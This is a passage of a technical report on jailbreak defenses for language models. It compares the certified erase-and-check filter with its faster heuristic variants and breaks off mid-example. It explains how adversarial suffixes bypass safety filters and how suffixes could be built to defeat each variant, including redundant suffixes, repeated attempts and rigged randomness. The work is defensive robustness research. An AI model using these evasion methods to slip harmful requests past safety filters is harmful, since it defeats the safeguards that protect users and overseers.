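# What is lost when certified defenses are approximated by cheaper heuristic variants

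## What a certified defense promises and why it costs so much

A certified defense protects a machine-learning model and comes with a mathematical proof that no attack within a stated limit can succeed, including attacks that nobody has invented yet. Most defenses have no such proof, and their designers instead test them against known attacks and report the results. Certifying a single input can take minutes of computation or thousands of runs of the model. Researchers who propose a certified defense therefore often propose a heuristic variant as well, which follows the same idea with less computation but isn't covered by the proof.

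### Adversarial inputs and threat models

The attacks at issue here change a model's input and leave the model itself unchanged. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) altered a photograph of a panda so slightly that a person sees no difference. For every number in the image, they worked out whether a small increase or a small decrease would raise the error of GoogLeNet, an image classifier, and then moved the number by 0.007 in that direction. This step matches the smallest difference that an 8-bit image file can store. GoogLeNet classified the altered copy as a gibbon, as the review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) recounts.

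Language models have a similar weakness. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a chatbot that refuses a request for dangerous instructions but complies when the user adds a short string of seemingly random words to the end. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a method from 2023, searches for such strings automatically. Its attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal, was as high as 84% on models such as GPT-3.5, with strings of only 20 tokens (words or pieces of words). These strings are easy to notice, but the attacker is the user and doesn't need to hide them.

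No defense can stop an attacker who may change anything, since someone free to swap the panda for a photograph of a gibbon will always get "gibbon". Every claim about a defense therefore needs a threat model, which specifies exactly which changes an attacker may make to an input and what the attacker knows. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) also include the attacker's goal, and point out that without a threat model, a claim of robustness is either impossible or trivial to refute.

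B(x) is the set of everything the attacker may turn an input x into. For an image, B(x) might contain all images in which no pixel value differs from the original by more than 0.007. For a prompt, it might contain the prompt followed by any string of up to 20 tokens. Carlini and colleagues recommend assuming that the attacker knows exactly how the defense works. The defender may keep a small secret if it is easy to replace and impossible to extract, such as random numbers drawn fresh for every query.

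An attack outside B(x) can hurt the people who rely on the defense without refuting it. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, warn that rotating or shifting an image usually falls outside the threat models for which certificates exist. Similarly, a certificate against appended strings does not cover a rephrased request.

### The certificate

Write f(x) for the model's output on x, such as the class of an image or the label "harmful" or "safe" for a prompt. A certificate is then an implication, which Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, write in essentially this form:

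if cert(x) = 1, then f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ in B(x).

Here cert(x) = 1 means that the certification procedure approved x. The guarantee must then hold for every input in B(x). A color image of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers. If the attacker can raise or lower each number by one step or leave it unchanged, B(x) contains 3^150,528 images, a number with more than 70,000 digits. A string of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 can take about 10^90 forms. Nobody can run a model on all of these, so a proof has to cover the whole set at once.

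*Cascading Robustness Verification* (Maleki and Adibi, 2026) describes a common way to do this for classifiers. The method is based on the largest lead each wrong class could gain over the right class under any change in B(x). If that lead is below zero for every wrong class, no allowed change can flip the answer. The exact lead is very hard to compute, so the usual program computes a number that is provably at least as large. If that number is below zero, the true lead is too.

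A procedure of this kind is sound, meaning that it never certifies an input that an attack within the threat model can break, but it is usually not complete. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) defines a complete procedure as one that also produces a successful attack whenever the input is not robust, so it leaves no case undecided. An incomplete procedure may fail to certify an input that no attack could break. Maleki and Adibi show this by applying two methods to the same network and the same handwritten 8. The looser method gave an upper bound of +0.0355 on the lead of the class "2", which does not rule out a successful attack. The tighter method gave an upper bound of −0.1793, which proves that no allowed change makes the network classify this 8 as a 2.

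An incomplete procedure fails to certify some inputs on which the model is robust, which inconveniences the user, whereas an unsound one certifies inputs on which an attacker can still fool the model.

Even a sound certificate proves only that the output stays the same, and that output may already be wrong. Cullen and colleagues describe a classifier that gives every input the same class, so it earns a certificate everywhere but is useless. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs for which they can prove that the output is correct under every attack in the threat model.

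### Why a failed attack proves little

Tests instead measure empirical robustness, the share of test inputs on which every attack tried has failed. Carlini and colleagues call robustness a negative goal because the defender has to show that no attack works, which a record of failed attacks cannot establish. Random testing is even weaker evidence because it doesn't search for failures as an attacker would. If a system fails one time in a billion, a million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of hitting a failure.

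Attacks also fail for reasons that have little to do with robustness. Many attacks use the model's gradient to find the small change to an input that does the most damage. A defense that scrambles the gradient can stall this search without removing any of the damaging inputs. An attacker who knows about the scrambling can recover the gradient by querying the model, or can optimize a different function. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, found a related problem with defenses that randomly alter a prompt before the model processes it. The randomness disrupted their attack's search, so the measured robustness was far higher than they believe the true robustness is.

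The serious test is an adaptive attack. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) defines this as an attack constructed after the defense is completely specified, using knowledge of that defense and limited only by the threat model. The strength of an adaptive attack depends on the skill of the person who designs it. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) broke thirteen published defenses whose creators had attempted adaptive attacks of their own, and concluded that designing such attacks can't be automated.

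### Two bounds on the same unknown number

True robust accuracy is the share of inputs on which the model is right and no attack in the threat model can make it wrong. Every certified and correctly classified input belongs to that share. Every input that some attack has broken lies outside it. So the unknown number sits between the two that researchers can measure:

certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ empirical robustness.

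Suppose a designer tests a defense on 1,000 inputs. The procedure certifies the correct answer on 400 of them, so certified accuracy is 40%. Attacks break 250, counting those the model got wrong from the start, which puts empirical robustness at 75%. For the remaining 350 inputs, the designer has neither a proof nor a successful attack, so the true robust accuracy could be anywhere from 40% to 75%. Better proofs or attacks can only narrow this range, by raising the lower bound or lowering the upper one.

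Real gaps can be wider than this. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) compares two networks on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, with changes of up to 8/255 to each pixel value. The first was trained on attacked images, a method called adversarial training. It withstood AutoAttack, a standard battery of attacks, on 41.62% of the images, but the verifier could certify 0.0%. The second was trained to make proofs easier, and it scored 36.80% under attack and 35.8% certified. The first network may be more robust, as its higher score under attack suggests, but only the second has a useful guaranteed minimum accuracy against all changes of that size.

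The figures in each pair are not exactly comparable, because the certified figures cover only the first 500 test images. On another dataset, TinyImageNet, the second kind of network has a certified figure (32.6%) slightly above its figure under attack (32.30%), which would be impossible under the inequality if both figures came from the same images.

### Where the cost comes from

A proof has to cover every input in B(x), whereas an attacker needs only one that the network gets wrong. Complete verification is NP-complete for networks with ReLU units, which are very common, and the running time of known methods can grow exponentially with network size. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) noted in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that no exact method had scaled beyond networks with about 100,000 activations. In 2026, De Palma allowed the verifier up to 600 seconds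 per image on a seven-layer network.

Some methods save time without weakening the guarantee. Maleki and Adibi ran a fast verifier first and used a slow one only on the inputs the first could not certify. Both verifiers are sound, so a certificate from either is enough. On a set of handwritten digits, this cut the total time from 156 minutes to 72 and raised the certified share from 22% to 36%, partly because the slow verifier failed to converge on some inputs that the fast one could certify.

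Certified defenses for larger models usually require many model calls per input. Randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an input and takes the majority class, works with a network of any size, but Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies to certify each image. That took 110 seconds per photograph from ImageNet, a large image collection, compared with 0.15 seconds to make a prediction from 100 copies without certifying it. Zargarbashi and colleagues give around 2,000 model calls per input as typical. For prompts, the added computation comes from exhaustive checking. Erase-and-check, a filter that Kumar and colleagues propose, deletes tokens and checks what is left. The number of checks grows in proportion to d if the attacker may only append up to d tokens, but as n^d if the attacker may insert them anywhere in a prompt of n tokens.

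One exception is the networks Brau and colleagues describe, whose construction limits how strongly any change in the input can affect the output. With this limit, called a Lipschitz bound, a certificate takes only a single run of the model, but the bound requires restrictions on the architecture and training. Transformers, the type of network behind current language models, depend on attention layers, and standard attention layers have no such bound. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional image networks.

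That gives designers a strong incentive to take shortcuts. Kumar and colleagues reasonably argue that many applications may not need a certified guarantee and may be better served by a faster procedure that does well in tests. Designers usually do one of three things: run a random sample of the checks, search for the checks most likely to expose an attack and run only those, or assume something about the attack and prove a result that holds only if the assumption is true. For instance, they might assume that an adversarial string stops working once a few of its characters change.

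The invented defense from earlier was certified on 40% of inputs and survived attacks on 75%. If a faster variant survives the same attacks on the same 75% of inputs, the upper bound on its robust accuracy is still 75%, but the lower bound is zero until someone proves something about the variant. How much there is to prove depends on which part of the "for every" guarantee still holds under the shortcut.

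## Erase-and-check and its three faster variants

Erase-and-check has an unusually short proof, so it is easy to see which part each shortcut removes. Kumar and colleagues start from a safety filter, a classifier that labels text as harmful or safe. Such a filter may recognize nearly every ordinary harmful request and still fail when an attacker adds a few well-chosen tokens. Erase-and-check runs the filter on the prompt and on many shortened copies of it, and rejects the prompt if the filter flags any of them.

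### How the procedure works

Suppose the attacker may only add tokens to the end of a prompt. The defender chooses d, the length of the longest suffix that the defense should withstand, and the procedure takes these steps:

1. Run the filter on the whole prompt, and reject the prompt if the filter labels it harmful.
2. Erase the last token, run the filter on the remainder, and reject the prompt if the filter labels the remainder harmful.
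3. Repeat step 2 until d tokens are gone.
4. Accept the prompt if the filter has labeled all d + 1 texts safe.

Kumar and colleagues illustrate this with a request for bomb-making instructions followed by six nonsense words. If each word is one token and d = 10, the filter checks eleven texts. Six still contain at least one nonsense word, one is the request alone, and four are the request with its end cut off. The attacker can choose nonsense words that make the filter misjudge the six texts that contain them, but cannot influence how it judges the request alone.

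### The proof

Let P be the harmful prompt, α the suffix and |α| its length in tokens. If |α| is at most d, then P is one of the texts that erase-and-check runs through the filter. So if the filter flags P, erase-and-check must reject P + α. This holds whatever α contains, so 21 runs of the filter can cover all of the roughly 10^90 possible strings of 20 tokens.

The filter may also be random, as when a language model gives different answers to the same question. For this case, Kumar and colleagues state the result as an average over a set of harmful prompts (their Theorem 1):

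average of erase-and-check(P + α) ≥ average of filter(P), for every α with |α| ≤ d.

Both functions equal 1 if the text is flagged and 0 otherwise. The inequality holds because erase-and-check runs the filter on P as well as on the other texts, so it is at least as likely to flag P as the filter alone is.

The right-hand side doesn't contain α, so researchers can compute the certified accuracy on harmful prompts just by counting how many unmodified harmful prompts the filter flags. They don't need to run any attack, and a new attack can't lower the result as long as it stays within the threat model. The certified accuracy is also the same for every d, although the running time depends on d.

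Kumar and colleagues built two versions of the filter. One is Llama 2, a general-purpose language model, instructed to answer "harmful" or "not harmful". It flagged 92% of the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench, a standard collection. Because its answers vary, they drew 60,000 samples from these requests, enough to estimate the figure to within one percentage point with 99.9% confidence. The other is DistilBERT, a much smaller network, which they trained on 400 of the harmful requests and 400 safe ones. It flagged all 120 harmful requests they had held back, which gives a certified accuracy of 100%.

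The 100% figure may overstate the filter's accuracy. Kumar and colleagues report 99% in their code repository, which would correspond to one missed request out of 120. Even a perfect score on 120 requests is compatible with a true miss rate of about 2.5%. The held-out requests also come from the same collection as the training examples, so the filter could do worse on requests worded differently. The theorem guarantees only the accuracy the filter has on clean prompts, so the certificate doesn't cover a harmful request that the filter misses without a suffix.

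### Why one flag is enough

Erase-and-check rejects a prompt if the filter flags even one remainder, whereas randomized smoothing takes a majority vote. Kumar and colleagues compared the two rules on the same set of remainders. With d = 20 and a 15-token suffix, 15 of the 21 remainders still contain part of the suffix. If the attacker gets the filter to label all 15 safe, a majority vote accepts the prompt, even though the filter would flag the original request. Kumar and colleagues prove that majority voting cannot certify a suffix longer than half of d. Erase-and-check's rule certifies suffixes up to length d.

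Voting protects a classifier against errors in both directions, but a safety filter needs this less because users have little reason to add tokens to a harmless prompt to make the chatbot refuse it. The certificate therefore covers only harmful prompts that an attacker tries to pass off as safe.

This rule causes more false alarms, because every extra check is another chance for the filter to flag a fragment of a harmless prompt. To limit these, Kumar and colleagues instructed Llama 2 to answer "not harmful" when a request was too short or incomplete, and they trained DistilBERT to accept shortened safe prompts. With up to 20 tokens erased from the end, the procedure accepted 97% of safe prompts using Llama 2 and 98% using DistilBERT.

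However, those safe prompts were easy ones written by ChatGPT, and a typical one asks for an account of Marie Curie's life. Some false alarms on harder prompts are unavoidable. For example, if the filter flags AdvBench's request for a tutorial on how to make a bomb, erase-and-check must also reject a request for a tutorial on how to make a bomb shelter, because "shelter" could be an attacker's suffix. *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (Lin, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes erase-and-check as effective against harmful requests but prone to refusing harmless ones.

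### How the number of checks grows

Suffixes are the cheapest attack to certify against. Kumar and colleagues also consider two broader threat models:

- **Insertion:** the attacker may place one block of up to d tokens anywhere in the prompt. The procedure must try erasing every block of up to d neighboring tokens, which means roughly n × d checks for a prompt of n tokens. If the attacker may insert k separate blocks, the number grows as (nd)^k.
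- **Infusion:** the attacker may scatter up to d tokens throughout the prompt. The procedure must try erasing every set of up to d tokens, hence the n^d growth.

The proof is the same in all three cases, because one of the remainders must equal P. The defender has to choose the threat model in advance. The suffix version gives no guarantee against a single token added at the start of a prompt, since erasing from the end cannot remove that token and leave the rest.

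Kumar and colleagues timed the procedure on safe prompts averaging about 14 tokens, with DistilBERT as the filter and a single Nvidia A100 GPU. Safe prompts take longest because the procedure can stop early only when the filter flags something. The table also gives the number of texts to check for prompts of 14 and 100 tokens, calculated from the definitions above.

| Threat model | Most tokens erased | Checks, 14-token prompt | Average time on the safe prompts | Checks, 100-token prompt |
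|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suffix | 20 | 14 | about 0.05 s (estimate) | 21 |
| Insertion | 30 | 105 | 0.30 s | 2,566 |
| Infusion | 6 | 6,476 | 28.11 s | about 1.27 billion |

The insertion and infusion times work out to three to four milliseconds per check, and the suffix estimate uses the same rate. Two other figures also suggest a suffix time of less than a tenth of a second. An earlier version of the paper reports at most 1.5 seconds for Llama 2 with up to 30 tokens erased from the end, and the revised version reports that DistilBERT is up to 20 times as fast.

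The 0.30 seconds for insertion is low partly because the prompts are short. A 14-token prompt has nothing left to erase after 14 tokens, so raising the maximum number of erased tokens from 10 to 30 only increases the time from 0.28 to 0.30 seconds. At the same rate per check, a 100-token prompt would take about 8 seconds in the insertion mode. Certifying that prompt against six scattered tokens in the infusion mode would take about six weeks.

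So the case for a faster procedure is strong for infusion, reasonable for insertion on longer prompts, and weak for suffixes.

### The three variants

The proof requires the filter to check every remainder, and these checks take nearly all the time. Kumar and colleagues' three variants keep the filter and still reject a prompt if the filter flags even one text, but they check fewer texts or choose them differently.

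**RandEC** checks the full prompt and a random sample of the remainders. With d = 20 and a sampling ratio of 0.3, it runs the filter on the prompt and six of the 20 remainders. At this setting it detected more than 90% of the attacked prompts and took less than 0.03 seconds per prompt. Kumar and colleagues write that RandEC "does not have certified safety guarantees" because it skips some remainders. Its performance approaches that of the certified procedure as the sampling ratio approaches one. It can't produce more false alarms than the certified procedure, which checks every text that RandEC checks.

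The random sample includes the original harmful prompt in only about 30% of runs. Most detections above that rate must come from other remainders, such as the harmful request with part of the suffix still attached. Evidently, many of the suffixes in the test stopped working once they lost a few tokens.

**GreedyEC** searches for the tokens whose removal most increases the classifier's score for the "harmful" class. It tries erasing each token in turn, keeps the deletion that raises this score the most, and repeats the process on the shortened prompt. If the harmful score ever exceeds the safe score, it rejects the original prompt. With nine iterations, GreedyEC detected more than 94% of prompts with suffixes of up to 20 tokens, in less than 0.06 seconds each. It wrongly rejected fewer than 4% of safe prompts.

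GreedyEC doesn't need to know where the attacker put the extra tokens, but Kumar and colleagues note that more iterations don't necessarily bring it closer to the certified procedure. With nine iterations it removes at most nine tokens, so against a 20-token suffix it never checks the original prompt without the suffix. Its success again depends on the suffix failing once some of its tokens are missing.

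**GradEC** turns the choice of tokens into a problem that gradient methods can handle. Give each token a switch mᵢ, with 1 for "keep" and 0 for "erase". If every combination of switches is allowed, an exhaustive search has to try 2^n settings. GradEC instead lets each switch take any value between 0 and 1, and multiplies the token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it inside the network, by that value. It then adjusts the switches to make this quantity as small as possible:

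Loss(filter(m · P), harmful) + λ · (1/n) · Σ (1 − mᵢ)²

Here m · P is the prompt with its embeddings scaled by the switches. The first term is small when the filter labels the scaled prompt as harmful. The second, weighted by λ, penalizes erasing so that most tokens stay. A "temperature" setting falls during the optimization, which pushes the switches toward 0 or 1. At each iteration, GradEC rounds the switches, builds the corresponding text and runs the filter on it. GradEC rejects the prompt if the filter flags any of these texts and otherwise accepts it, although there may be a text it never built that the filter would flag.

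GradEC was the weakest of the three in the revised paper. After 100 iterations, it detected 76% of the attacked prompts.

Kumar and colleagues state in their repository that all three variants lack certified guarantees and need testing against attacks such as GCG to show that they work. The percentages reported for the variants therefore measure empirical robustness, though they appear beside certified figures of similar size. DistilBERT's 100% is a lower bound on detection for any suffix of up to d tokens, whereas RandEC's 90% is the detection rate for one set of suffixes.

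An earlier version of the paper, which did not yet include GreedyEC, reported that RandEC needed to check only 20% of the remainders to detect more than 90% of attacked prompts, and that GradEC passed 90% after six iterations. The revised version raised the sampling ratio to 30% and lowered GradEC's result to 76%, despite many more iterations. Between the two versions, Kumar and colleagues changed how the attack chooses its replacement tokens and trained the classifier for ten passes through the data rather than five. Either change could explain the difference. The certified accuracy with Llama 2, which does not depend on the attack, was 92% in both versions.

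### What the GCG test measured

Kumar and colleagues adapted GCG to make DistilBERT label harmful prompts as safe. The attack starts by appending dummy tokens to the harmful prompt, then uses the classifier's gradient to find promising replacements. It builds a batch of candidate suffixes, each with one token changed, keeps the one with the highest score for the "safe" class, and repeats.

With twelve tokens, the attack reduced the detection rate of the filter on its own to zero. The variants' results look impressive by comparison, since they raised detection to between 76% and 94%.

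But the attack's objective contains only the complete prompt, P + α. It doesn't reward a suffix for still fooling the filter after RandEC has cut off its end or GreedyEC has removed its most useful tokens. In Kumar and colleagues' code, one script takes the trained classifier and a suffix length, runs GCG and saves the attacked prompts to a file. The evaluation then runs each variant on these saved prompts, so the attack can't adapt to the variant.

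This is not an adaptive attack by the definition Athalye, Carlini and Wagner gave in 2018. The attacker knows everything about the filter but doesn't use the fact that the defense also erases tokens. An adaptive attacker would change the objective. Against RandEC, for example, they could search for a suffix that makes the filter label P + α safe, along with as many of the shortened versions as possible. Such a suffix is harder to find because the same tokens have to work at many different lengths, but the published test doesn't measure how much harder.

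The sample of 120 test prompts was also fairly small, so a detection rate of 90% has a standard error of nearly three percentage points. The choice of attack matters far more, since running the same attack on thousands of prompts would still not show how often the defense detects a suffix designed to survive erasure.

Another problem with the choice of suffixes is that they are the one mode in which the certified procedure already needs little compute. Kumar and colleagues say that the variants are significantly faster than the original procedure, which is easy to believe for infusion. But an average harmful prompt of about 16 tokens becomes 36 tokens long with a 20-token suffix, and full erase-and-check runs the filter on it at most 21 times, compared with seven times for RandEC. RandEC therefore gives up the certificate to save around 0.04 seconds per prompt, at the rate estimated above.

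GreedyEC may not save anything here. On a 36-token prompt, it runs the classifier 36 times in the first iteration, 35 times in the second, and so on. If it doesn't stop early, nine iterations take 288 runs, compared with 21 for the certified procedure. A GPU can process many short texts together, which would help explain why GreedyEC still takes under 0.06 seconds, but the certified procedure could do this too. When comparing how running time grows, Kumar and colleagues claim an advantage for GreedyEC over erase-and-check only for insertion and infusion.

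The test therefore leaves out the cases that would justify the variants. Kumar and colleagues say they tested no attacks in the infusion mode because they knew of no existing ones. They could have adapted GCG to place its tokens at scattered positions, much as they adapted it to attack DistilBERT. A fixed sampling ratio wouldn't make RandEC fast enough in any case, since checking 30% of 1.27 billion remainders would still take almost two weeks at the same rate.

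### Later tests

Later researchers have tested the full procedure against attacks other than GCG. *JailbreakBench*, a shared benchmark of attacks and defenses for language models, includes erase-and-check, set to erase at most 20 tokens and to use Llama Guard, a language model trained to detect harmful content, as the filter. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports results for four attacks on four models. The highest success rate of any attack was 24% on Vicuna, 25% on Llama 2, 8% on GPT-3.5 and 10% on GPT-4.

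These successes are consistent with the theorem. Of the four attacks, only GCG just appends a string to the request. PAIR uses a language model to rewrite the request until the target complies, and the other two rely on ready-made jailbreak prompts. Erasing 20 tokens from such an input may not leave a request that the filter would flag. Some successes may also involve requests that Llama Guard misses without any attack, which the certificate excludes. Lin and colleagues ran an adaptive version of PAIR against erase-and-check, with success rates between 2% and 12%. This suggests that the procedure has some practical value against attacks that the proof doesn't cover.

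Neither set of results includes RandEC, GreedyEC or GradEC, and there seems to be no published test of these variants against suffixes designed to defeat them. Their detection rates still come from the original GCG experiment.

Djema, Fouchal and Flauzac argue in *Explain-Delete-Defend* that erase-and-check is too slow for real-time use because it has to evaluate hundreds of versions of a prompt. One of their two faster methods instead estimates how strongly each token influences the filter's decision, erases the most influential ones in a single step and runs the filter once more. Erase-and-check does need hundreds of checks against insertions, and more against infusion, but it needs only 21 against a 20-token suffix. Deleting tokens in a single step also loses more of the proof than RandEC does, because RandEC has a known chance of checking the original prompt, whereas the single-step method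 recovers it only if the influence estimates pick out exactly the tokens that the attacker added.

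## What each fast variant still guarantees in the worst case

RandEC has a known chance of checking the original request, so it keeps a guarantee, though a much weaker one than the certificate. GreedyEC keeps a guarantee only against a single added token, and GradEC keeps none. Kumar and colleagues report measured detection rates for the three variants but no lower bounds. The bounds below are this report's own derivations, and the small examples are invented to show what the definitions allow.

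A variant's floor is the detection rate it provably reaches against every attack in the threat model. As before, P is the harmful prompt, α is the attacker's suffix, and d is the largest number of tokens the procedure erases.

### RandEC and the sampling ratio

RandEC checks the attacked prompt P + α and a random sample of its d remainders. Suppose it samples m of them, all equally likely, and the attacker has to choose the suffix without knowing the sample. One of the d remainders is P itself, so the sample contains P with probability m/d. Whenever it does and the filter flags P, RandEC must reject the prompt. Averaged over a set of harmful prompts, this gives:

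average of RandEC(P + α) ≥ (m/d) × average of filter(P), for every α with 1 ≤ |α| ≤ d.

This is the erase-and-check bound multiplied by the sampling ratio. With d = 20 and six sampled remainders, the guaranteed minimum is 30% of the filter's accuracy on clean requests. That gives 30% for DistilBERT, if it flags every clean request, and 27.6% for Llama 2.

No better bound is possible without knowing more about the filter. If a suffix makes the filter label every text except P as safe, RandEC detects the attack only when it draws P, which is 30% of the time. The attacker has the best chance of achieving this with a suffix of exactly 20 tokens, because the other 19 remainders then all contain part of the suffix. With a shorter suffix, some remainders are the request with its end cut off, and the attacker cannot influence how the filter labels those.

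Sampling every remainder with equal probability gives the defender the best worst-case guarantee. The 20 probabilities of being in a sample of six must add up to six, so they average 0.3, and if they are unequal, at least one is below 0.3. An attacker who knows the probabilities can choose the suffix length for which RandEC is least likely to draw P.

Each additional check raises the guaranteed minimum by five percentage points, so guaranteeing 90% requires checking 18 of the 20 remainders. RandEC then runs the filter 19 times, including once on the full prompt, whereas the certified procedure runs it 21 times. Skipping those two checks gives up a tenth of the guarantee and, with DistilBERT, would save less than a hundredth of a second.

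Like the certificate, the floor covers only attacks that add a suffix of at most d tokens. Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, tested erase-and-check on jailbreak prompts written in fluent language, such as role-play and hypothetical scenarios. These prompts contain no block of text whose removal would leave a plain harmful request. The attacks succeeded equally often regardless of how many tokens were erased. RandEC has no floor against such prompts at any sampling ratio.

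### Why RandEC scored 90% in the test

RandEC detected more than 90% of the attacked prompts, three times its floor, because the filter also flagged remainders that still contained part of the suffix. If the filter would flag s of the 20 remainders, a random sample of six includes at least one of them with probability

1 − C(20 − s, 6) / C(20, 6),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. This probability is 30% for one such remainder, 52% for two, 79% for four and 92% for six. To detect 90% of prompts with 20-token suffixes, RandEC therefore needs a filter that flags more than five of the 20 remainders on average. Only one of these is the clean request, so the suffixes must have been brittle.

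Attacks on language models are similarly brittle. *SmoothLLM* (2023), which proposes a defense that randomly changes characters in a prompt, reports that inserting 10% more characters into GCG suffixes reduced their success rate to below 1%.

But brittleness depends on the attack, and an attacker can choose a less brittle suffix. SmoothLLM's guarantee assumes that a suffix always fails once a certain number of its characters change, but Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025) write in *Towards Realistic Guarantees* that this assumption "rarely holds in practice". A suffix that still works after losing some of its tokens could lower RandEC's detection rate from 90% toward 30%, and nothing in RandEC's design prevents this.

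### Repeated attempts

The 30% floor applies to a single submission, but an attacker can submit the same prompt again. Suppose the filter flags only P and RandEC draws a new sample each time. Each attempt then has a 70% chance of getting through, and the chance that at least one of t attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.3^t, which is 91% for two attempts and 97.3% for three.

Randomized classifiers are weaker against an attacker who can keep trying. If such a classifier labels an input correctly with probability p, it does so N times in a row with probability only p^N. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) calls this the Nag Factor, after children who keep asking until their parents give in. Lucas and colleagues compared ordinary randomized smoothing with a version that reuses the same noise for every prediction. Against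 repeated attempts, the ordinary version was less robust at every setting they tried, including the usual 100 noisy copies of each input. They advise avoiding randomness where possible.

However, a fixed sample does not improve RandEC. If the attacker knows which six lengths RandEC erases, they can use a suffix of one of the other 14 lengths. RandEC then never checks P, so the floor is zero. If the sample is fixed but secret, the attacker can try a different suffix length each time. Only six lengths are covered, so at least one of the first seven attempts must succeed. The table gives the chance that at least one attempt succeeds, again assuming that the filter flags only P.

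| Attempts | New sample each time | Fixed secret sample, new suffix length each time | Fixed sample known to the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% | 100% |
| 2 | 91% | 92.1% | 100% |
| 3 | 97.3% | 98.2% | 100% |
| 7 | 99.98% | 100% | 100% |

The defender could also compute the sample from the prompt and a secret key, so that repeating an identical prompt always gives the same result. An attacker could get around this by changing one token of the suffix, which produces a new sample. Limiting attempts would help more, but even if the provider suspends an account after its first rejected prompt, the attacker has a 70% chance of succeeding on the first try.

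The worst-case guarantee also requires random numbers that the attacker can neither predict nor control. *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards* (2023) describes attacks on randomized smoothing in which someone with access to the defender's random number generator alters the noise to make the certified radius too large or too small. An attacker with the same access to RandEC's generator could keep P out of every sample.

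Full erase-and-check does no sampling, so with DistilBERT as the filter, it gives the same answer every time and repeating a request doesn't help the attacker. With Llama 2, the filter's answers vary, so the certified 92% also applies to only one submission. If Llama 2 flagged each clean request 92% of the time, independently on each try, an attacker with three attempts would have up to a 22% chance of succeeding at least once.

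### Tokens scattered through the prompt

The number of remainders is much larger in the infusion mode, where the attacker may put tokens anywhere. For an attacked prompt of 40 tokens and up to six erasures, it is

C(40, 1) + C(40, 2) + … + C(40, 6) = 4,598,478.

If only one of these remainders is the original request and RandEC checks 1,000 of them, its floor is about 0.02% of the filter's accuracy. An attacker who keeps the filter from flagging any of the other remainders could submit the prompt about 3,200 times before the chance of being caught at least once reached 50%. A floor of 30% would require about 1.4 million checks per prompt, which would take well over an hour at the speed Kumar and colleagues measured for DistilBERT.

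The guarantee for insertion falls between those for the other two modes. If the attacker may insert one block of up to 20 tokens anywhere in a prompt that ends up 40 tokens long, there are 610 possible remainders, and checking 100 of them gives a floor of 16%. RandEC's guarantee is therefore smallest for infusion, the mode that most needs a faster procedure.

### How GreedyEC can miss the original request

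GreedyEC repeatedly deletes the token whose removal raises the harmful score the most. Let the original request consist of two tokens, A and B, and let the attacker append two more, x and y. The filter flags a text if its harmful score is above 0.5. It gives the clean request AB a score of 0.95 and the attacked prompt ABxy a score of 0.10. The other scores are invented so that GreedyEC takes a wrong turn:

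| Iteration | Scores of the texts GreedyEC tries | Text it keeps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bxy 0.30, Axy 0.20, ABy 0.15, ABx 0.12 | Bxy |
| 2 | By 0.35, Bx 0.25, xy 0.05 | By |
| 3 | B 0.40, y 0.05 | B |

GreedyEC deletes A, a token of the harmful request, in the first iteration. It can't put A back, so it never checks AB, and none of the texts it checks scores above 0.5. A fourth iteration would delete B and leave nothing, so GreedyEC accepts the prompt however long it runs. Full erase-and-check with d = 2 checks ABxy, ABx and AB, and rejects the prompt at the third check.

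Deleting a harmful word can raise the harmful score because the network scores tokens in combination, and x and y may disguise the request best when A is present. The attacker can influence the score of every text in the table except B, since all the others contain x or y. The only condition in the example that the attacker can't arrange is therefore that B looks harmless on its own, as many fragments of harmful requests do.

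GreedyEC has a guarantee against one added token, wherever the attacker puts it. Its first iteration tries every text with a single token removed, so one of these texts is P. If the filter flags P, the highest score in that iteration must be above 0.5, and GreedyEC rejects the prompt. The example shows that this guarantee does not extend to two added tokens.

Greedy searches do have a guarantee under certain conditions. In *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification*, Lei, Wu and colleagues (2018) study the same kind of search from the attacker's side. The attacker tries to raise a classifier's score for a chosen class as much as possible with a limited number of changes to a text. They prove that finding the best set of changes is NP-hard in general. However, a greedy search reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible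 score if the score is submodular, which means that a change never adds more after other changes than it would have added before them.

The example has increasing returns, since deleting y from ABxy raises the score by only 0.02, but deleting it once x is gone raises the score by 0.80. An attacker can create this pattern with a redundant suffix, in which x and y each hide the request on their own. GreedyEC then gains almost nothing from deleting either one first. Redundancy also works against RandEC, because the filter still misjudges a prompt when only part of the suffix remains.

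Lei and colleagues prove submodularity for two simplified kinds of text classifier, a convolutional network without some of its usual layers and a recurrent network with one-dimensional hidden units. DistilBERT is a transformer, so these proofs don't cover it. Even for a submodular score, GreedyEC is guaranteed to reach only 63% of the best value, which may not be enough to flag the input. If the best reachable score were 0.75, the guarantee would be 0.47, just below the threshold for flagging.

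### How GradEC can get stuck

GradEC gives each token a switch between 0 (erase) and 1 (keep) and adjusts the switches by following the gradient. A single added token is enough to defeat it. Let m be that token's switch, suppose the switches of the request's own tokens stay at 1, and let the harmful score be

h(m) = 0.9 − 2.4m + 1.7m².

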